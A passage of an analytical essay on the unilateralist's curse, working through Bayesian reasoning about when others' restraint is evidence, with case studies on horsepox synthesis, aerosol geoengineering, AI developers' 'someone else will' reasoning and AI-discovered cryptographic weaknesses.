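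[t/(1 − t)] × [t/(2 − t)]^(n−1) = 1

For one person, the solution is 50%, so they should act on any signal for B. For three people, it is 74%. A signal of that accuracy gives odds of about 2.9 to 1 in favour of B. Each of the other two members who holds back multiplies those odds by 0.59, and together they bring the odds back to even.

Baldava's simulation also approximates how real people behave, using data from Lewis and colleagues. When the reward is one cent, the average threshold is 75.8% in a group of three and rises by only 0.025 percentage points for each additional member. The table compares this threshold with the best one and gives the chance that a group whose members all use the same threshold opens B when the reward is in A.

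| Group size | Best threshold | Typical threshold in Baldava's simulation | Wrong action with the best threshold | Wrong action with the typical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 76% | 19% | 17% |
| 5 | 82% | 76% | 16% | 26% |
| 20 | 93% | 76% | 9% | 69% |
| 50 | 97% | 77% | 6% | 93% |

People with these thresholds are only partly naive. They wait for a signal that is right about three times in four, while a naive actor would follow one barely better than a coin toss. That is cautious enough in a group of three, but they barely adjust for group size, so groups of twenty open the box in most of the rounds when they should leave it closed.

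Thresholds also vary widely around the average, and the least cautious members matter most when anyone can act. In Baldava's simulation, individual thresholds have a standard deviation of 13.5 percentage points. Allowing for this variation raises the chance of a wrong action in a group of twenty from 69% to about 78%. These figures depend on simple curves that Baldava fitted to the original results, so the contrast between small and large groups is more reliable than any single percentage.

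The best strategy in this game doesn't depend on the size of the reward, because a larger reward raises the cost of both kinds of mistake equally. People nevertheless become more cautious when more money is at stake. In Baldava's simulation, the average threshold rises by 4.4 points when the reward is a dollar instead of a cent. Three people would then use a threshold of about 80%, above the ideal 74%.

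### Blame and the wish to decide

Some participants declined to act even when their evidence suggested that acting was desirable. Lewis and colleagues attribute this caution to people's reluctance to be solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome. This reluctance partly offset the tendency to act too readily, but was usually weaker. Lewis and colleagues found less excessive action when only a few people could act and those people knew the stakes were high.

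A juror who votes to convict so as not to be the one who frees the defendant may feel the same reluctance to be responsible. People who want to avoid responsibility, whether by voting to convict or by holding back, will tend to behave as the pivotal correction recommends without having asked what the others' choices imply. An experimenter who only counts how often people hold back can't tell whether they were making the correction or avoiding responsibility.

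The pivotal correction requires more caution as more people become able to act and less when the others have poor evidence, but fear of blame need not change with either factor. So fear of blame may prevent a good initiative that only two people could take, and do too little to prevent a bad one that any of fifty could take.

Being pivotal may also tempt people to act. Davenport and Winet, in *Pivotal voting*, found that the opportunity to tip a group's decision skews the votes of jurors and others towards whichever vote will produce a decision. Such voters try to settle the matter when they should be considering what the other votes imply.

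The wish to settle a matter could counteract fear of blame when one person can act alone. It would favour going ahead if that person sees holding back as leaving the matter undecided, but would have no clear effect if they see holding back as a decision in itself. Telling people that their choice may be decisive could therefore make some of them bolder, unless they also understand that it is decisive only if everyone else has held back.

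## When does other people's restraint count as evidence?

An actor who supposes that everyone else has held back learns something only if their restraint depends on the facts. Four colleagues' silence about a discovery is strong evidence against publishing it if they studied it and decided not to publish, but it is no evidence if they never heard of it.

The odds used earlier for signals also work for restraint:

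odds that the initiative is good = prior odds × weight of one's own signal × weight of each other actor's restraint

The weight of an actor's restraint is the probability that they hold back if the initiative is good, divided by the probability that they hold back if it is bad. A weight of 1 leaves the odds that the initiative is good unchanged, and the further the weight falls below 1, the more it lowers those odds.

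Suppose Erin is deciding whether to publish a discovery that four other scientists might also publish. Beforehand, publishing is as likely to be good as bad. Signals are 75% accurate, and Erin's is favourable. If her colleagues are naive, each stays silent 25% of the time when publishing is good and 75% of the time when it is bad, so each silence multiplies the odds that publishing is good by 1/3. If all four stay silent, the odds are 1 × 3 × (1/3)^4, or 1 to 27, which is a 3.6% chance that publishing is good. If publishing wrongly and staying silent wrongly are equally serious mistakes, she should publish only if this chance is above 50%.

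The table shows how the answer changes with what Erin believes about her colleagues.

| Erin's belief about her four colleagues | Weight of each silence | Chance that publishing is good |
|---|---|---|
| All are naive, able to publish and have looked into it | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| The same, but three rely on one shared assessment | 0.33, with the three counted as one | 25% |
| Naive, each with a 50% chance of being able and attentive | 0.71 | 44% |
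| All make the pivotal correction, in equilibrium | 0.76 | 50% |
| Naive, each with a 10% chance of being able and attentive | 0.95 | 71% |
| None would publish whatever they saw | 1 | 75% |

### Unable, unaware or not yet ready

If there is only a 50% chance that a colleague was able to publish and had looked into it, the colleague will usually be silent either way. The chance of silence is 62.5% if publishing is good and 87.5% if it is bad, and the ratio of the two is the weight of 0.71 in the table.

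Erin can follow her own signal if she thinks each colleague has less than a 43% chance of being in a position to act. In the mixed equilibrium, each of five actors also follows a favourable signal 43% of the time. The figures match because Erin learns as much from a colleague who deliberately ignores 57% of favourable signals as from one who has a 57% chance of never reaching a decision. If everyone in a group of five is this unlikely to be in a position to act, the naive rule is already an equilibrium.

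Inability to act can also be evidence, though. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take an initiative because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and stopped developing the means. If two of Erin's colleagues dropped the research for that reason, their inability to publish is as much evidence against publishing as a refusal would be. If she counts only the two who could still publish, she will put the chance that publishing is good at 25%, when it should be 3.6%.

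Other people may also have had too little time to act. Herrera and Hörner (2012), in *Biased Social Learning*, model investors who come across an opportunity at random moments and can see earlier investments but not earlier refusals. If nobody invests for a while, people may have declined or nobody may have come across the opportunity, but the longer this lasts, the more likely it is that somebody declined. In one of their examples, investors start with a 50% belief that the investment is good. If nobody has invested by the time five people, on average, would have come across it, that belief has fallen to 30%. It never falls below 27%, because the remaining investors become so reluctant that their inaction is hardly informative.

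These investors know how often people come across the opportunity. Without that knowledge, Erin couldn't tell a year when nobody looked from a year when several people looked and declined. Herrera and Hörner contrast their model with an earlier one by Chamley and Gale. In that earlier model, people may also delay in the hope that others will invest first and reveal what they know, so silence is partly a sign of waiting.

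Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, study people who invest one after another without knowing their place in the queue. Someone who sees no earlier investments may simply be near the front. With a favourable signal, the odds that the investment is good are

(1 − (1 − p)^n)/(1 − p^n)

where n is the number of people in the queue. For five people with 75% accuracy, that is a 57% chance. The odds are always above 1, so the absence of earlier investments never outweighs one's own favourable signal.

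Erin would be wrong to use the 57% figure. A scientist who publishes later can make her restraint pointless, whereas an investor's return doesn't depend on what later investors do. Erin is pivotal only if the colleagues who haven't yet decided will also hold back, and conditioning on that brings the chance back to 3.6%.

The difference can be large even when few people are involved. Suppose an opportunity to publish lasts four years, and on average one other naive scientist a year gets the chance to take it. After a year in which nobody has published, the chance that publishing is good, given Erin's favourable signal, is 65%. If she supposes that nobody else will publish in all four years, it falls to 29%. The lower figure is right if she cares only about whether the discovery comes out, but if she also cares how soon, the right figure is between the two.

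People can read too much into others' inaction. Cavatorta and colleagues tested their theory on 195 participants, using signals that were 70% accurate. When participants had a favourable signal and saw no investments, investing was the best choice whatever strategy the others followed. Only 71% invested in groups of three, 46% in groups of ten and 41% in groups of nineteen. The mistake cost little in the larger groups, where the odds in favour of investing were barely better than even. Other people make the opposite mistake. In the experiments in Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2017), some participants allowed fully for systematically missing information, while many formed their beliefs as if it didn't exist.

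### An unknown number of actors

If Erin doesn't know how many other people could publish, using the average number makes her too cautious.

Suppose there are either no other scientists or eight naive ones, with equal probability. Eight naive scientists would rarely all stay silent, so if Erin supposes that nobody else publishes, there is a 98% chance that there are no others and a 73% chance that publishing is good. When there were certain to be four naive scientists, which is the average here, the chance that publishing is good was 3.6%.

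*Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) finds the same effect in auctions where bidders know only how the number of rivals is distributed. A low bid is most likely to win when there are few rivals, so a bidder who wins with one has less reason to think that others saw something worrying. A bidder who wins with the lowest bid can conclude that there were no rivals, so there is no winner's curse. Bidders in the middle of the range face the strongest curse, because they may well have beaten several people with worse signals.

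The number of actors may also depend on whether the initiative is good. Lauermann and Wolinsky (2022), in *A common-value auction with state-dependent participation*, analyse auctions in which the unseen number of bidders varies with the item's true value. A dangerous discovery might similarly attract more scrutiny than a harmless one. Suppose Erin would have come across the discovery in either case, but six naive colleagues will have studied it if publishing is bad and only two if it is good. Silence from all of them is then less likely if publishing is bad than it was with four colleagues, and the chance that publishing is good rises to 51%. If instead six colleagues will have studied it when publishing is good and two when it is bad, the chance falls to about 0.1%.

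### Shared evidence

Multiplying the weights is correct only if people's errors are independent. If three of Erin's colleagues rely on the same assessment, she has two independent warnings instead of four, and the chance that publishing is good is 25%. If all of her colleagues rely on it, the chance is 50%, whether there are four of them or forty.

Even people who think for themselves may rely on the same evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) argues that Condorcet's independence assumption requires the facts themselves to be the last influence common to all the jurors' votes. In a courtroom, and in many expert panels, everyone sees the same body of evidence, which may be misleading. Agreement among jurors then shows how to interpret the evidence, but not whether it is misleading.

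Suppose Erin and four colleagues have read the same safety report, which reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time. It is hard to interpret, and each reader understands it correctly 75% of the time. Suppose also that Erin thinks it supports publishing and the other four think it doesn't. There is a 96% chance that they have understood it and she hasn't, which leaves a 3.6% chance that it supports publishing. But the report itself may be wrong, so the chance that publishing is good is 13%. That chance wouldn't fall below 10% however many more readers of the report held back.

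Shared errors weaken the curse as well as the correction, because they leave fewer independent chances for somebody to be too optimistic. If three of five naive actors rely on the same assessment, the chance that the group takes a harmful initiative falls from 76% to 58%.

People often miss this kind of overlap. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments in which many people double-counted information that reached them by more than one route. An actor who did this with other people's refusals would be too cautious. An actor could also give refusals too little weight by assuming that people relied on the same source when they had done their own tests.

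### What the others assume about each other

Erin's colleagues may be making the pivotal correction too. If they are, their four silences together only cancel her own signal in equilibrium, which leaves a 50% chance that publishing is good instead of 3.6%.

Experiments suggest that many people are closer to naive. Game theorists call players *cursed* if they neglect the connection between what other people do and what those people know. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares theories of this neglect with average bids from three games that Holt and Sherman reported in 1994.

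| Game | Bid if people infer correctly | Bid if people ignore what others know | Actual average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect should raise bids | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| Neglect should lower bids | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Neglect should make no difference | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

If people bid too much because they enjoy winning, they should bid too much in all three games. But they bid too little in the second, as they would if they ignored what others know.

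Still, Erin shouldn't assume that her colleagues are naive. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that all four are naive and that all four make the correction. The chance that publishing is good, supposing that everyone is silent, is then 40%, well above the midpoint between 3.6% and 50%. People who make the correction are silent more often than naive people, so supposing that everyone is silent makes it more likely that her colleagues make the correction, and their silence is then weaker evidence against publishing.

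### Different interests

So far, we have assumed that Erin's colleagues want the same outcome she does. If they have private values, they may hold back for reasons unrelated to the risk. A scientist whose employer forbids publication will stay silent whether publishing is good or bad, so that silence has a weight of 1.

Other people's restraint can even be good news when their interests are opposed to yours. In *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation*, Chen, Nguyen and Shum (2026) give the example of a cosmetics brand that wants to advertise to women and a beer brand that wants to advertise to men. Both are bidding to reach an internet user whose gender neither knows for certain. If the cosmetics brand wins, it can infer that the beer brand probably also had evidence that the user was a woman. Chen and colleagues call this the *winner's bliss*. In their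 two-bidder model, winning is good news about the item's value if the bidders are less than 50% likely to want the same thing, and bad news if they are more than 50% likely to.

The aerosol case could work the same way. Suppose a release will move rainfall either north or south, and each state wants more rain. If a southern state holds back because its evidence points to a northward shift, a northern state should take that as good news. If each state's signal is 75% accurate, the southern state's restraint would multiply the northern state's odds of benefiting by 3, while restraint by another northern state would divide them by 3. If two of the other four states were northern and two southern, their restraint would cancel out, and the northern state could rely on its own signal.

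This encouragement concerns only the northern state's interests. A northward shift would harm the south, so the release might still be bad for the world overall. An actor who wants to serve the common good needs to know what other people's restraint implies about the total effect.

In most real situations, people's interests are probably partly shared and partly opposed. *Winner's bliss* (Echenique and Ho, 2026) describes an oil company and a gas company bidding for the same offshore tract. If a survey suggests the tract contains oil, that is good news for the oil company and bad news for the gas company. But both would presumably like the deposit to be large, so a low bid from the gas company could mean either that the deposit is small or that it contains oil. Echenique and Ho study the case where interests are purely opposed, but think most markets combine the two.

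Other people's restraint is also stronger evidence when they had more to gain from acting. Chen and colleagues note that on a committee, agreement from an ideological opponent is more informative than agreement from an ally, because the opponent must have had strong evidence to overcome their leaning. Suppose an initiative is worth either +1 or −1, and estimates of its value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. If someone eager enough to act on any estimate above −1 holds back, the odds that the initiative is worth +1 are divided by 22. They are divided by about 5 if the person is neutral and needs an estimate above 0, and by only 2 if the person is reluctant and needs one above +1. So a company's rivals should worry more about its decision not to release something if it expected to profit than if it dislikes releasing anything.

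### Different or vague starting beliefs

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people start with the same beliefs, as Aumann's theorem requires, but the odds rule doesn't need this assumption. Erin only needs to know how likely each colleague was to hold back if publishing is good and if it is bad. A naive colleague with a 75% accurate signal will follow it if they started between 25% and 75% confident that publishing is good, and their silence has a weight of 1/3 wherever in that range they started. Someone who started below 25% would stay silent even after a favourable signal, so their silence is no evidence. Someone who started above 75% would publish even after an unfavourable one, so Erin could never be pivotal. If signals were 90% accurate, the range would widen to 10–90%, and differences in starting beliefs would matter less.

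Erin's own starting belief still matters. If she was initially 90% confident that publishing is good, the silence of four naive colleagues lowers her confidence to 25% instead of 3.6%. She should also ask why their starting beliefs differ from hers. If they are pessimistic because they remember an earlier accident, their pessimism is also evidence.

A harder problem arises when people have no definite starting belief. Ryan (2019), in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, considers jurors who know only that the prior probability of innocence lies within some range. They compare the worst expected result of each vote over that range and choose the vote for which it is best. Ryan shows that these jurors can't decide how to vote just by supposing that they are pivotal.

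The same thing can happen to Erin. Suppose the prior chance that publishing is good could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and each naive colleague has a 10% chance of being able and attentive. Her favourable signal raises the range to between 43% and 92%. If she publishes, the worst case is the low end, where she has a 43% chance of being right. If she holds back, the worst case is the high end, where publishing is probably good but nobody else is likely to do it, and the chance of the right outcome is only 32%.

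Normally, Erin could ignore cases where somebody else publishes, but they matter here because she judges the two options by different probabilities. Under this rule, she does best by publishing with a probability of about 39%, which gives a 55% chance of the right outcome whether publishing is good or bad. She strictly prefers to randomise because it protects her against being wrong about the prior, whereas actors in the earlier equilibrium randomised while indifferent between the two options.

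Vague beliefs can also make the group's decisions worse. *Unanimity under Ambiguity* (Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues, 2024) shows that when jurors have vague priors and must be unanimous to convict, their best shared strategy may not be an equilibrium, although it was one in McLennan's proof. If the range of beliefs after a guilty signal overlaps with the range after an innocent one, a shared strategy can sometimes produce fewer wrongful convictions and fewer wrongful acquittals than any equilibrium in which conviction is possible, but individual jurors would depart from it. Majority rule has a similar weakness. Ryan describes a 2016 result by Ellis that if jurors are unsure enough which verdict is more likely to be right after either signal, there can be an equilibrium in which they all vote by tossing a coin.

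These results depend on people judging each option by its worst case. Anyone who picks a best guess within the range can make the pivotal correction as before. The vagueness also may not matter if other people's restraint is strong evidence. If Erin's four colleagues were naive and had certainly looked into the discovery, the chance that publishing is good would be at most 13% for any prior between 20% and 80%. Holding back would then be best even by the worst-case rule.

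### When people already hold back too much

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which well-meaning people in unilateralist situations should become less likely to act alone, by enough to remove the curse. They also consider the objection that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks and dissidents whose contemporaries opposed them. If other pressures already discourage people from acting alone, further caution could do more harm than good.

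Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers presumably didn't think leaking them would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among these people, he would have had to keep the papers secret.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that history may be misleading, since successful acts of defiance may be rarer than failures but easier to remember. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders, many of whom might have supported him. Including outsiders is a reasonable way to account for the interests of everyone affected, but it adds little evidence about the consequences of a leak, because the outsiders hadn't read the papers.

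Bostrom and colleagues' main reply is that the curse can be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm. Scholars in past centuries may have deferred so much to authority that the curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. They think this is less true of science today, which rewards originality and being first, so the curse may now be a greater danger there than ever.

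The odds rule provides a different answer to part of the objection. If Ellsberg's colleagues would probably have kept quiet out of loyalty or fear of prison even if they favoured a leak, their silence was weak evidence against leaking. In Erin's example, if each of four colleagues would publish on only one favourable signal in ten, their silence leaves her with a 71% chance that publishing is good. Under the odds rule, the pressures that make people too timid also reduce the caution that the pivotal correction requires, which they would not do if the correction relied on an imagined vote.

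But an actor can still become too cautious by adding the correction to caution they already have. In the model with estimates on a scale, the best threshold for five actors is 1.13. If fear of punishment already makes all five wait for an estimate that high, they need no further correction. If each added another 1.13, raising the threshold to 2.26, the chance that at least one of them takes an initiative worth −1 would fall from 8% to 0.3%, but the chance that they all miss one worth +1 would rise from 5% to 58%.

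## Can a scientist, a laboratory or a state correct its own risk judgment this way?

A scientist, a laboratory or a government could make the pivotal correction with rough guesses in place of exact probabilities. This takes five steps:

1. Name the initiative, meaning the exact step that would be hard to undo.
2. List everyone else who could take it.
3. Ask why each of them has not.
4. Require stronger evidence in favour, the more their restraint reflects doubts about the initiative.
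5. Check whether it would be cheaper to ask them than to guess.

The initiative needs to be named carefully, because one project can contain several. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, which pass an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of half. Releasing altered mosquitoes is one initiative, and publishing the instructions for making them is another. Anyone who knows the instructions can publish them, but only someone with a suitable laboratory can make the mosquitoes, so the two decisions need different lists of who could act.

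How much stronger the evidence must be depends mainly on how many other people were able to act, had looked into the initiative and would have gone ahead if they had liked what they found. Suppose there are m of them on average, and the actual number varies around m in the way that counts of rare, unconnected events do (a Poisson distribution). If they are naive and their signals have accuracy p, the chance that none of them acts is e^(−pm) when the initiative is good and e^(−(1−p)m) when it is bad, where e is about 2.72. Supposing that nobody else acts therefore divides the odds that the initiative is good by

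e^((2p−1)m)

The table shows how confident an actor should be on their own evidence alone before going ahead, if the others' signals are 75% accurate.

| Average number of others who looked and could have acted | Confidence needed if both mistakes are equally bad | Confidence needed if a harmful action is twice as bad as a missed opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 62% | 77% |
| 2 | 73% | 84% |
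| 4 | 88% | 94% |
| 8 | 98% | 99% |

The bar is lower if the others relied on the same evidence or were making the correction themselves. But it is 62% with one informed colleague and 98% with eight, so a guess about why people held back can easily change the decision.

Asking the others works best when everyone knows who else could act and can discuss the initiative without causing the harm they fear. American microbiologists were in roughly that position in 1974, when some of them worried about recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a large group agreed to pause the research until they had discussed the risks together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for continuing. In the earlier examples, groups that voted made far fewer mistakes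 than groups that relied on the pivotal correction, so when people can safely talk, doing so is better than guessing what the others think.

### The horsepox synthesis

David Evans and Ryan Noyce, virologists at the University of Alberta, built horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from scratch. Smallpox killed perhaps 300 million people in the 20th century before its eradication in 1980. According to Defense One's *It's Getting Too Easy to Create Dangerous Viruses* (2017), the work took about six months and $100,000 and used only commercially available technology. *PLOS One* published the work on January 19, 2018. Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight* (2018) objected that the same techniques could be used directly to recreate smallpox.

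In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one scientist in a hundred pursues research that should be left alone. If each of a hundred scientists had a 1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one would make it is 63%. To keep the group's risk down to 5%, each scientist's risk would have to be about 0.05%.

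The horsepox team took at least two initiatives, making the virus and publishing the methods. Noyce and Evans, in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, write that their work shows that probably no viral pathogen is beyond the reach of synthetic biology. According to a case study from Pandora Report (2024), the team gave three reasons for the synthesis: to show that it was possible, to develop a virus that attacks cancer cells, and to develop a possible smallpox vaccine. A vaccine developer needs the virus, but doesn't obviously need everyone else to know how to make it, so a good case for making the virus wouldn't automatically be a good case for publishing the methods.

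The low price suggests that few laboratories would have been unable to afford the synthesis, but more may have lacked the skill. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall concluded in *Biosecurity implications for the synthesis of horsepox, an orthopoxvirus* that such work was technically challenging and would remain so even after publication. If they are right, fewer teams had the choice to hold back, so the evidence from their restraint is weaker and calls for less correction. The difficulty also means that the published methods would help fewer attackers, which is a reason to worry less.

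We can mostly only guess why these teams didn't make the virus. Some may have thought it too dangerous, many probably never considered it, and others may have seen no point. Koblentz, in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found that the scientific case for a horsepox-based smallpox vaccine was weak and the business case even weaker. If other virologists passed over the project for that reason, their decision is evidence against it even if they never thought about bioterrorism, because a project's value depends on its benefits as well as its harms. If a team didn't make the virus because it couldn't find funding, that is not evidence against the project unless funders had considered the idea and turned it down.

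So Evans's team could have reached almost any answer from the table, depending on whether they thought one other team or eight had seriously considered the project. But the size of the possible harm may matter more here than the number of teams. If a harmful synthesis would be a hundred times as bad as a missed opportunity, a team would need to be 99% confident even if nobody else in the world could do the work. Allowing for two other informed teams would raise this to 99.6%, and no one can judge a risk finely enough to tell those two figures apart. The correction makes more practical difference when the two possible mistakes are closer in size, because a reasonable person acting alone might then go ahead.

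Critics had objected in public for months before *PLOS One* published the paper, so the authors and the journal didn't have to imagine what other people thought. Journals also face a unilateralist situation of their own, since an author can take a rejected paper to another journal. According to Bostrom and colleagues, one group of scientific journals dealt with this by agreeing to screen for papers especially open to misuse and to get outside advice on them. They did so after two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help with bioweapons.

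If the team had asked other laboratories before starting, it would have risked spreading an *information hazard*, which is true information that people might use to cause harm. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) treats horsepox as an instructive example, because the published methods led to media coverage that spelled out their implications. A scientist who telephoned twenty laboratories to ask whether they would make the virus would also have told them that it might be possible. Some of them would never have thought of it themselves, so the survey would have increased the number of people who could act.

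But a scientist doesn't need to ask everyone. Suppose, as in Erin's case, that a scientist has one favourable signal that is 75% accurate, and that two colleagues each have a 10% chance of having considered the question. Their silence is weak evidence against the project, lowering the chance that it is good only from 75% to 73%. If both colleagues study the project and advise against it, the chance falls to 25%, and if both approve, it rises to 96%. The safest people to ask can judge the risk but have no laboratory in which to act on what they learn.

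A lack of protest is no better evidence than a lack of imitators. In January 2020, Tonix Pharmaceuticals, which had funded the horsepox work, announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox. Koblentz (2020) observed in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* that hardly anyone seemed to notice. If people weren't paying attention, the company would have been wrong to take their silence as approval.

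### Sulphate aerosols and the free driver

Twenty is a convenient number of states for an example, but nobody knows how many actors could cool the planet with aerosols. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thought that it would be cheap and easy for any country and that most cities could afford it. A state making the correction doesn't need an exact count. In the model with estimates on a scale, the best threshold rises from 1.13 to 1.84 when the number of actors goes from five to twenty, so miscounting by a factor of four changes the threshold by less than the typical error in an estimate.

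It is harder to say why each state has held back. A government may doubt that the benefits would exceed the side effects, and that doubt counts as evidence. But it may also have no aircraft ready, fear how its neighbours would react, or like its climate as it is.

The last of these reasons creates a problem that the pivotal correction can't solve, which the economist Martin Weitzman called the *free-driver* problem. The name plays on the free rider, who leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone. Using aerosols costs so little that the state that wants the most cooling can impose its choice on all the others.

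Suppose five states agree about all the effects of releasing aerosols, but want the planet to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 degree. If any of them can add aerosols and none can remove them, the planet cools by 1 degree. If each state's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cooling and the cooling it wants, the total loss is 2.16, compared with 1.56 if the technology didn't exist and 0.59 at the best compromise, a cooling of 0.44 degrees. The states all know the facts already, so the one that wants 1 degree would learn nothing by supposing that the others would hold back.

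In practice, states would disagree about the effects and the ideal temperature, which makes each refusal weaker evidence. In the earlier example of an initiative worth either +1 or −1, a neutral actor's refusal divides the odds that the initiative is good by about 5. If each state also has a national interest for or against cooling, and these interests vary as much as the errors in the states' estimates, a refusal divides the odds by about 3. If the interests vary twice as much as the errors, a refusal divides the odds by 2. Nineteen refusals of this weaker kind would still be overwhelming evidence against cooling if they were independent, but governments probably rely on many of the same climate models, and a mistake in those models would mislead them all.

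A state could separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking the others what they expect a release to do to rainfall and temperature before asking whether they want one. If their forecasts are gloomier than its own, it should correct its forecast. If the forecasts match, the disagreement is about preferences. A state that wants to serve the common good should still weigh the harm to those who object, but it should not treat their objections as evidence that it has misjudged the facts.

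Conflicting preferences need some kind of bargain or vote. Weitzman proposed that countries should vote on the amount of cooling, and that increasing it should require more than a simple majority. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a nation might want to take part in such a vote but intend to go ahead whatever the result. If the other four of five capable nations agree to accept the result, it seems unfair to let the fifth influence their decisions when it won't give up anything itself. Excluding it might also encourage nations to accept the result.

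Aerosols also differ from a published discovery because they fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two. A state would have to keep replacing them while other states protested, threatened sanctions or interfered. This gives the world more chances to correct a mistake, but it also makes other states' restraint weaker evidence against acting, since they may be holding back only for fear of sanctions.

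### "If we don't, someone else will"

An AI developer may defend a risky step by arguing that a rival will take it anyway. This can't be a reason to act in the basic model, where Bostrom and colleagues assume that an initiative has the same value whoever takes it. If the rival is certain to go ahead, the developer isn't pivotal and gains nothing by acting.

To turn this into a reason for acting, the developer has to add that it matters who takes the step, or when. Let r be the probability that a rival will go ahead if the developer holds back. Let V be the expected value of the step if nobody else would take it, after the pivotal correction, and let B be the benefit of having this developer take it, or take it first, if a rival would do so anyway. Then

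expected gain from going ahead = (1 − r) × V + r × B

Suppose the step is harmful, with a V of −10. Going ahead then makes sense only if r is above 91% when B is 1, or above 67% when B is 5. If B is zero or negative, no value of r is high enough. A developer who is sure that a rival will act therefore still has to show that its own involvement would improve matters.

Developers are likely to overestimate B. Each may believe it is more careful than its rivals, but if five developers each believe they are the safest, at least four are wrong. Those who overrate themselves most are also the most likely to go ahead on these grounds, so selection biases the estimate of B too. B should also include any effect on the pace of the competition. If one developer's release makes the others hurry, there may be less time for safety work than if that developer had waited.

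It is also hard to estimate r, because it partly depends on what rivals believe about each other. Suppose two developers face a V of −10 and a B of 1, and each is 95% sure that the other will go ahead. The formula gives each an expected gain of 0.45 from acting, so both act, and both predictions come true. If each had thought the other only 50% likely to act, both would have held back, which is better for everyone. In that case, a credible promise to hold back would help more than a more accurate estimate of the risk.

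The rival's decision to go ahead may not even be good evidence that the step is worthwhile. It normally would be if the rival had the same goals and independent information. But a rival that goes ahead only because it expects others to do so may think the step is just as harmful as everyone else does.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced this problem in 1939. Bostrom and colleagues describe how he noticed that splitting uranium atoms released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction and an enormously powerful bomb possible. He correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may well have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the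 bomb, after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. He also thought he had underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. In terms of the formula, he had started with too high an r and too high a B.

AI developers have written versions of the argument into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, but only after confirming that this had happened. OpenAI also had to acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 made a similar allowance and extended it to cases where a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability. Waiting for confirmation removes the guesswork about r and prevents two developers from each relaxing their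 rules because they expect the other to, but a developer that waits gives up any advantage of going first.

### AI and encryption in late 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were not publishing their methods. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had called for an immediate move to newer encryption (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The weaknesses don't affect the new standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

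Publishing the methods would be an initiative in the strict sense, since either company could do it alone and nobody could undo it. Each company knows much more for this decision than Evans's team did, because it knows that at least one other laboratory had the same kind of information, looked at it closely and chose not to publish. But both companies consulted the government about what to disclose, so their restraint is closer to one judgment than two. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting American systems, so its preference for secrecy may partly reflect its own interests.

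Silence from foreign laboratories is even harder to interpret. A government that had found the same weaknesses and wanted to exploit them would keep quiet, just as it would if it had found nothing.

Anthropic and OpenAI have reason to delay publishing even if somebody else will discover the weaknesses soon, because every month without a published method gives them and everyone else more time to change their encryption. Two laboratories found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others may follow. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Delay is less useful for messages that spies have already intercepted and stored, since a later discovery would expose those too.

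Nobody knows how long the delay will last. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites estimates that Chinese AI models are only 90 days behind American ones. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing their progress with the government in private since the summer. If both accounts are right, a Chinese laboratory could already have a model capable of making some of the same discoveries. But the laboratory may not have used it to look for them, and a general lag of 90 days is weak evidence of how long one particular piece of mathematics will take.

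A few months earlier, in July, Anthropic had made the opposite choice about publication. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication gave cryptographers useful information but gave criminals very little. A post by Willison (2026) the next day included the argument that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because new codes for the internet are being chosen now. A weakness in a scheme is easy to fix before anyone has adopted it.

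The public dispute in December was mostly about a different initiative, continuing the research at all. Geo News reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, though VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and demand a first look at significant findings.

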